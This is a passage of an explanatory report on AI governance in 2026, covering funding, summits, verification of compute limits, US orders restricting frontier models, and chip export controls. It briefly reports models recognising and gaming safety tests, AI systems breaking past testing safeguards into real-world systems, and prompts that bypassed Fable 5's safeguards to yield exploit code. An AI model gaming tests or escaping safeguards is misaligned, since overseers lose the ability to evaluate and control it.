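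The next wave of money will come largely from the AI companies' own shares. Smith cites an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away about $37 billion, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on AI companies' valuations.

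Grantmakers share this worry. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked colleagues how likely the leading companies were to lose 80% of their value within two years, and how exposed safety funding would be. A fall of that size would cut the $37 billion to about $7 billion. The conflict of interest may be worse than the financial risk. A think tank might depend on donors who hold Anthropic shares while recommending a rule that would lower the value of those shares.

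When Smith asked Berger about the impression that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it is "definitely not". Tuna told Stanford PACS in an interview that more than $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving came from other donors. Based on Berger's rough comparisons with the Gates Foundation, that was perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the total. More donors make a think tank less dependent on one couple, but they offer little protection if the new donors made their money at the same few AI companies.

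### The charge of undue influence

Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed in 2025 that such donors had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a small circle, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported his claim and Open Philanthropy's reply that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits of AI.

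In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Coefficient, which the Bull Moose Project places at the centre of the network, has given much of its money to causes such as global health, so the $5.9 billion doesn't measure spending on AI campaigning.

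Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for this to show that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concerns. He also described the network as "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claim.

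The evidence that these groups overlap is stronger. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that published an open letter in November calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One METR board member previously advised another evaluation group, Transluce. The head of a third, Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser. None of this shows that anyone has changed a finding, but groups that share donors, staff and assumptions are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may count for less than agreement among unconnected groups.

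Sacks thinks talk of future catastrophe threatens the AI industry, but Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that it helps AI companies avoid regulation of present harms. SB 53 gives both views some support, because its rules apply to the biggest companies but require little that those companies weren't already doing.

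### Funded staff in government offices

Bordelon (2023) reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to start, trains such fellows and helps them find one- or two-year placements. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that Open Philanthropy had also been an early backer of OpenAI.

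Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon replied that the programme is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. This answers only part of the objection, because a programme can attract people who share its donors' priorities without screening anyone, and a fellow who hopes to work in the field afterwards has reason to stay on good terms with its main donor.

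AI companies have paid for similar help. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed AI fellows in Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Congress could avoid both conflicts of interest by paying for its own experts. Until it does, an office that refuses outside fellows may have to rely on lobbyists, who are even less neutral. Offices could at least disclose who pays each fellow and keep fellows away from bills that directly affect the funder.

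### Advice or public pressure?

The compute threshold supports the case for expert advice, since it was a technical idea that became law with little public campaigning. California is a less clear example, because the failed campaign there may have created the demand for advice. The governor turned to experts only after vetoing the campaigners' bill, SB 1047, and the experts' report then led to SB 53.

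Something similar may have happened in 2023. Weiss-Blatt complained in Techdirt's *2023* that calls for a moratorium had spread from the media to politicians' talking points. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, took part in a Senate forum on AI. No moratorium followed, but in October the White House adopted a reporting rule based on the researchers' threshold. Public alarm may have persuaded politicians to act, while the advisers supplied a measure they could adopt.

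The causes are even harder to separate in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on September 10 that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had gone viral. Six days later, a bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur", FedScoop reported. The representatives presumably meant the summer's break-ins, which would have alarmed Congress even if nobody had campaigned.

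*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation by a Stanford student newspaper, attributes the growing support for a slowdown to a planned and well-funded effort. But in 2023 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for one because they could lose their influence with AI companies.

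## What do people working on international coordination do?

People who work on international coordination try to get governments to accept common rules, or at least to share what they know. A government can regulate the developers that operate or sell in its territory, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and their models can cause harm anywhere. Other countries have little control over these developers. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI.

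### The jobs

Diplomats and summit teams negotiate texts, looking for wording that every government can sign. They circulate a draft and collect objections months before leaders meet, and sometimes they are still changing the text at the end. The Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety from November 9, 2026, exists in at least two versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds "verification" to that list. It also adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the six original states and leaves out one company, Sakana AI.

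Secretariat staff continue the work between meetings. At the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, they wrote the AI principles on which the G20 based its own in 2019. They also collect companies' answers to a questionnaire about the Hiroshima Process, the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI. UN staff organise meetings for 193 member states, many of which have no AI specialist in their delegation.

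Standards negotiators work on more technical documents, such as ISO 42001, the AI management standard that Anthropic is certified to meet. National standards bodies nominate experts, who go through the comments on a draft one by one. An ISO draft generally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country can't block it alone.

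Other people organise unofficial talks between experts from rival states. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. Organisers choose participants whom officials at home will listen to. They also arrange visas and interpreters, and help draft a joint statement in both languages. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. These statements are not binding, but they give officials wording that experts on both sides have accepted.

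Partnership on AI's *Global Government Engagement Lead*, a job advertisement from a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners, describes a role that involves very little direct negotiation. The person hired will write briefing books for the chief executive before meetings with government leaders, with recommendations on what to say. Before a summit, they will rank the officials worth meeting, schedule the meetings and prepare talking points. They will also answer governments' calls for evidence, often to tight deadlines, and support the group's representation at bodies such as the Council of Europe. Other duties include tracking new laws and entering data about every meeting. The job requires a relevant master's degree or at least seven years' equivalent experience.

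### How experts from 29 countries agree on a report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the risks. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

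More than 30 people write the International AI Safety Report. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 secretariat staff, nine at AISI and five at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The writers decide which comments to accept.

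Under the UK government's procedures, the chair and secretariat should first seek consensus. If the panel can't agree, the chair decides, and the report can record dissenting views. The UK government drew on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the report's principles, but the IPCC gives governments much more control. Their delegates must approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, by consensus. This makes the summaries hard for governments to disown, but it also slows the process. The IPCC's last full assessment took about eight years, while Bengio's team publishes roughly once a year.

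*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, suggested one compromise, in which an advisory council could change a UN report's wording if two-thirds of its members approved each amendment. This would give politicians a stake in the text without giving each of them a veto. However, two-thirds of them might vote to remove an accurate but embarrassing sentence.

The 2026 edition concludes that models are improving quickly but unevenly, and that more of the improvement now comes from techniques applied after the main training run. It finds more evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise a test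 and exploit its loopholes.

AISI's and Anthropic's experience later in the year supported the finding about tests. The estimate that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour was out of date within months, although the team publishes shorter updates between editions. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in useless rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. The report recommends no policies, which probably helps experts from China, India and Saudi Arabia work on the same document.

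Governments have mostly used the International AI Safety Report as briefing material. The UK government presented the first edition as evidence for the Paris summit, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) said the second would inform the summit in India. Panel members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page, updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu. Laws that exist because of the report are much harder to identify. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the second edition's list of nominating countries.

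### From Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Main results | What happened to the promises |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They backed a scientific report. Some governments and companies also agreed on testing before release. | The report appeared. Testing happens, but it is voluntary in Britain and the United States. |
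| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risk. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their testing institutes. | Most of the leading developers published frameworks, though several signatories missed the deadline. The institutes formed a network. Governments never agreed on thresholds. |
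| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. | The statement contained few promises that anyone could check. The United States and Britain refused to sign. |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. | The commitments are voluntary, and it is too early to judge most of them. |

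The summits' names show how the emphasis changed: the AI *Safety* Summit at Bletchley, the AI *Action* Summit in Paris and the AI *Impact* Summit in New Delhi. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain, by contrast, complained that the Paris statement covered national security too little and was too vague about global governance.

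American politics explains only part of the change. As more countries joined, more of the participants had no frontier developer and worried about being left behind. Organisers who want 80 signatures have to offer something to governments that can't afford AI chips. In a foreword to Bengio's 2026 report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls fair access to computing power and data essential, alongside safety.

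The testing institutes' network has been more practical. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint exercises in which institutes test the same models, including in languages other than English, and compare their methods. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, so multilingual testing can find flaws that English tests miss. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

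### Declarations after the break-ins

The break-ins of 2026 put safety back on the international agenda. In September, the leaders of Norway, Finland and 18 other countries, with the president of the European Commission, issued a statement that cited AI systems getting past testing safeguards and into real-world systems. The statement, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before release and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries had signed by the next day. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the Finnish list of signatories.

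The Paris Call followed on November 9. Its signatories promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This ability could have helped with OpenAI's agents in July. But the promise to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and a second qualification limits it to what is appropriate and in line with existing practice. The signatories also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

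OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed Macron's Paris Call. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement. That seems right, since it sets no common limit on risk and gives nobody the job of checking compliance.

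In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence, and governments discuss policy in the dialogue. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The panel covers more subjects than Bengio's report, which narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

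On November 23, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that the framework could start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen, will have to do nearly all the persuading. The summit's declaration urged more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

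Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30, Burnham named the proposed deal the Manchester Compact. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims:

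- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Compact has no published text yet. Its main advantage over the Paris Call is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so either country could weaken the text.

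### What Washington and Beijing want

The Trump administration objects to international control in principle. In September 2025, the White House's Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. They argue that countries should adopt American technology and make their own rules, and that a global regulator would slow innovation and give authoritarian states a say in it.

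The administration does cooperate when it controls the terms, as it did when CAISI and AISI tested China's Kimi K3 together.

China says the UN should be the main forum. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and for all countries to have equal rights to develop it. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, a clear reference to American restrictions on chip exports. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials talk about safety and development together, so they are likely to ask for easier access to chips in return for accepting limits.

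Direct talks between the United States and China have produced little. Officials from the two countries held a formal meeting on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, but both sides gave up almost nothing by making it, and it ruled out something neither wanted. UN Secretary-General António Guterres is now asking all states to accept the same principle.

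### How could anyone verify a limit?

In September, Guterres said that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not address the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If two rival states agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain amount of computation, each would want to check that the other was complying.

The check would probably start with chips, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Each state would declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would compare the total with manufacturers' sales records, and a large gap would suggest a hidden site. They would then visit the declared sites to see what the chips were being used for.

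In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify that developers follow rules on large AI training runs without watching every chip. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take snapshots from a random sample of chips and check that they matched the record, repeating small parts of the training if necessary.

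Sampling chips works well at declared sites, but it can't reveal an undeclared data centre. If 1% of the declared chips are doing forbidden work and checking a chip always reveals such work, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% are, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same confidence.

Electricity use can help to reveal a secret training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, a 90-day run at the limit would need about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A run ten times larger over the same 90 days would need 450 megawatts, which is very hard to hide from satellites and grid operators.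 But a developer could spread the smaller run over a year, using about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and that much electricity use could pass for a factory's.

| Method | What exists now | What is only proposed | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres | Some national reporting on large models; estimates by outside researchers | An international register | Leave out a site or put it on a military base |
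| Chip counts | Manufacturers' sales records; American export licences | A shared count of who owns which chips | Smuggle chips, stockpile them beforehand or make them at home |
| Inspections | Agreed visits by evaluators to some companies | Foreign inspectors with a right of entry | Delay access or disguise training as ordinary customer use |
| Monitoring of power use | Satellite images, building permits and grid data | Routine sharing of meter readings | Split the work between sites, generate power on site or train slowly |
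| Records kept by chips | Research prototypes and some location checks | Tamper-resistant logs on all new AI chips | Alter the logs or use older chips |

Smuggling is the best-documented weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China the year before, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips would be enough for about four of the 90-day runs if they were all in one place. American officials missed them even though they were trying to stop the smuggling.

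Better algorithms already weaken compute thresholds. They would also force the limit down over time, so smaller sites would need to be checked. Inspectors would be working near trade secrets and perhaps military systems, so many governments would refuse them entry unless the equipment revealed almost nothing except whether the rule had been kept.

### What a treaty with inspectors costs

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful comparison because many of the chemicals it covers, like AI chips, have ordinary commercial uses. Negotiators in Geneva began serious work in 1980 and finished in 1992, and the treaty took effect in 1997. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, has about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. It does around 240 inspections of chemical plants in a normal year. In 2023 it confirmed that member states had destroyed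 the last of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons.

The cost is modest, since Britain spends nearly as much on AISI. The difficulty is time, because twelve years is longer than we have had the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Even if AI negotiators took only three years, the models they had in mind at the start would be obsolete when they finished.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped all cheating. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had carried out further chemical attacks. Members can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but apparently none has, partly because an accusation can hurt the accuser politically and might not be proved. An AI treaty would need routine inspections, so that asking for one didn't amount to an accusation.

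Treaties are weaker without inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of workers after signing it. When negotiators tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose companies' secrets without catching cheats. American officials would probably raise the same objections to inspections of data centres.

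### Is agreement hopeless while states compete?

The Express Tribune's report on Guterres's call describes international regulation of AI as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China are each seeking the upper hand. Recent declarations give this view some support, since those with more powerful signatories have so far had weaker texts. Neither country signed September's call for mandatory testing and a new institution. Two of the leading developers joined the Paris Call, which had much softer wording. Both countries backed the New Delhi declaration, but it gave them almost nothing to do about catastrophic risk.

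Rival countries have sometimes reached agreements, however. In 1972, during the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from colliding or provoking each other. Negotiators took less than a year, and neither side had to give up any ships. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and their captains could see whether the other side was following the rules.

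A similar agreement on AI incidents looks feasible. If an American company's model broke into a Chinese ministry during a test, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for an attack. A hotline and a promise to report such incidents quickly would protect both countries, which could set these up without agreeing on how fast AI should advance. The Paris Call's warning system could serve as a template, but China would have to join it or get an equivalent.

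Countries can also act without the two powers. *Future Trends in Global AI Governance* (Schiff, 2026) describes aviation safety as one of the most strictly enforced and consistent international regimes, with standards set through a UN agency. It works partly because a country can refuse to let unsafe airlines land. Governments that signed the September call could likewise require an independent test before companies sell frontier models to their citizens. The EU already has the power to restrict models on its market. A developer might release its models later in those countries, as many companies already do in Europe, but losing all of those markets would be expensive.

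This kind of partial agreement would do much less to control models that companies train and use only internally, because nobody needs to sell those abroad. It would also do little to slow development. CAISI estimated that a leading Chinese model was about six months behind in July, so a cap that bound only American companies might give China the lead within a year. A cap on training would need both governments to agree and some way to find hidden chips, and neither government has publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

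## Can governance keep AI development at a cautious pace?

Governments can delay frontier models, and the US government did so twice in the summer of 2026. Each delay lasted less than three weeks, and neither visibly slowed the research behind the next model. Most measures that would slow that research are bills, a draft treaty or companies' promises.

### What slowing down can mean

People who want slower AI may want different things. A company or government can delay a model's release while testing continues, or let only some customers use it. It can also slow training, for instance by restricting computing power, or halt research on more capable AI.

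Delaying a model's release and slowing research are easy to confuse because a developer can use a model long before the public does. If a company holds back a new coding model for two months but lets its own engineers use it to build the successor, customers wait while the research continues at full speed.

| Measure | Tools in use | Who can use them | Tools only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Company safety frameworks; voluntary government testing; EU powers to restrict a model | The developer; the European Commission, within the EU | A federal licence before release; emergency orders |
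| Limit access | Programmes for trusted customers; export controls on a model | The developer; the US Commerce Department | Fixed legal criteria for restricting a model |
| Slow training | A developer's own delays; export controls on chips | The developer; the Commerce Department, for foreign developers | Caps on computing power; waiting periods; limits on capability growth |
| Halt research | A developer's own decision to stop | The developer | A moratorium in law; an international treaty |

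No American agency seems to have clear authority to make a domestic developer train more slowly. Congress could grant that authority, but President Trump's executive order of June 2 rules out even mandatory licensing of releases, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

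American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could apply to an office in San Francisco. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

The government's stated reason was national security. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The order gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make a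 model impossible to trick.

Anthropic then tested other models on the same flaws, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order withheld an ability that anyone could get elsewhere, although Anthropic had an interest in finding this.

Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. CAISI also tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order completely.

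Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic he was lifting the restrictions because it had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic's promises go well beyond fixing one flaw and also include giving the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, computing power for tests, and quick warnings about serious ways around its protections.

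### Was the order political?

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

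Others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself. The company had called an earlier Mythos model too dangerous for general release, and Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said people will eventually take a company at its word if it describes its product as a munition.

Officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Dario Amodei had resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Transformer reported that the order resulted from a contest for influence around the president. One participant was David Sacks, who had publicly accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to restore access.

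The government's treatment of OpenAI that same month suggests that revenge wasn't the whole explanation. Politics and real worry about hacking could both have played a part, but without written reasons, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a law that makes them follow a transparent process based on technical facts.

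### What the order slowed

The order stopped customers from using Anthropic's two best models. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software lost it for two weeks, so the order hindered defenders as well as possible attackers. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, which may have slowed some research.

The published terms did not stop Anthropic from training new models. It released Mythos 5.1 about two months after the order ended, and two more frontier models by mid-November. Ball speculated to Kahn that people worried about extinction might welcome the order because it could slow AI development. Any slowdown was too small to see in Anthropic's release dates.

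### The delay of GPT-5.6

On June 25, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to the article, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

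OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview the next day. It sent the government the names of customers and got feedback on them. The company called this a short-term step that should not become the long-term default (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). After CAISI did more testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9.

The public therefore waited 13 days, but OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general launch anyway, so the request may have delayed the launch very little. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, came out in early September, eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 launch.

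A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said that companies alone decide when to release their models. That is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's models offline. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a right of appeal, a company can't know what it must do to pass, and officials can favour one developer over another.

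### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department requires a licence for chips above set performance limits. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Developers need chips to train models, run experiments and serve customers, so a shortage should slow all three.

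Chinese developers have been short of advanced chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on these chips, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A single large American data centre can hold that many chips, most of them better than Huawei's.

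The controls have not kept China far behind. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the rules. In July 2026, CAISI put a leading Chinese model about six months behind the American frontier. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls, since American companies were already ahead in 2022 and have more money. The best guess is that the controls have delayed Chinese developers by some months, and that they matter more for running large numbers of AI agents than for training one good model.

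Evasion has been extensive. An estimated 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, more than two-thirds of Huawei's maximum output for 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of smuggled or illegally exported Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also gained access to chips without smuggling, by renting them in data centres abroad.

This December, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Hashim and colleagues report that Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17.

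American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, far better than anything Huawei made, to approved Chinese customers. The following June, his administration barred British citizens from using Fable 5. Ball said he had "no words" for the contrast. Huang has called the controls a failure because they pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but they do have this effect, and it will weaken the controls over time.

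Chip controls can lengthen American companies' lead over Chinese ones, but they don't slow the leading developers. The American companies can use the extra time to work on safety or to get further ahead.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is six months ahead of its rivals could stop improving its models for three months to work on safety and still be three months ahead when it resumes, as long as the rivals carry on at their usual speed and learn nothing from the leader.

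Both assumptions may fail. Let *r* be the rivals' speed during the pause, where 1 is their usual speed, and let *m* be the number of months of progress they gain by copying or stealing the leader's methods. The remaining lead, in months of progress at the usual speed, is

6 − 3*r* − *m*.

| Rivals' speed | They get none of the leader's methods | They gain two months | They gain four months |
|---|---|---|---|
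| Half the usual speed | 4.5 months ahead | 2.5 ahead | 0.5 ahead |
| Usual speed | 3 ahead | 1 ahead | 1 behind |
| 1.5 times | 1.5 ahead | 0.5 behind | 2.5 behind |
| Twice | Level | 2 behind | 4 behind |

A company with a six-month lead can pause for at most (6 − *m*)/*r* months without falling behind. If rivals steal two months of progress (*m* = 2) and work 1.5 times as fast (*r* = 1.5), it can pause for about 2.7 months. Good security therefore gives the company more time for safety work, because rivals who steal its methods shrink its lead.

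If the leading developer slows down, its rivals might speed up because customers and investors move to them, or because AI starts doing more of their research. They might also slow down, since those that learn a lot by imitating the leader's newest products will have less to imitate if it stops releasing any.

The six-month figure roughly fits the American industry's lead over China, so it applies only if the American companies pause together. Their leads over one another are much shorter. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol 17 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and Roytburg and Nolan judged OpenAI's model only slightly behind. A company with such a short lead can pause for a few weeks at most before it loses first place.

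On November 30, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, found the 14-day wait almost laughable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from some critical level of capability. Six waits would then total 84 days at 14 days each, or between 12 and 18 months at 60 to 90 days each. These totals are upper limits on the time gained, because a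 company can keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

### The case for slowing down

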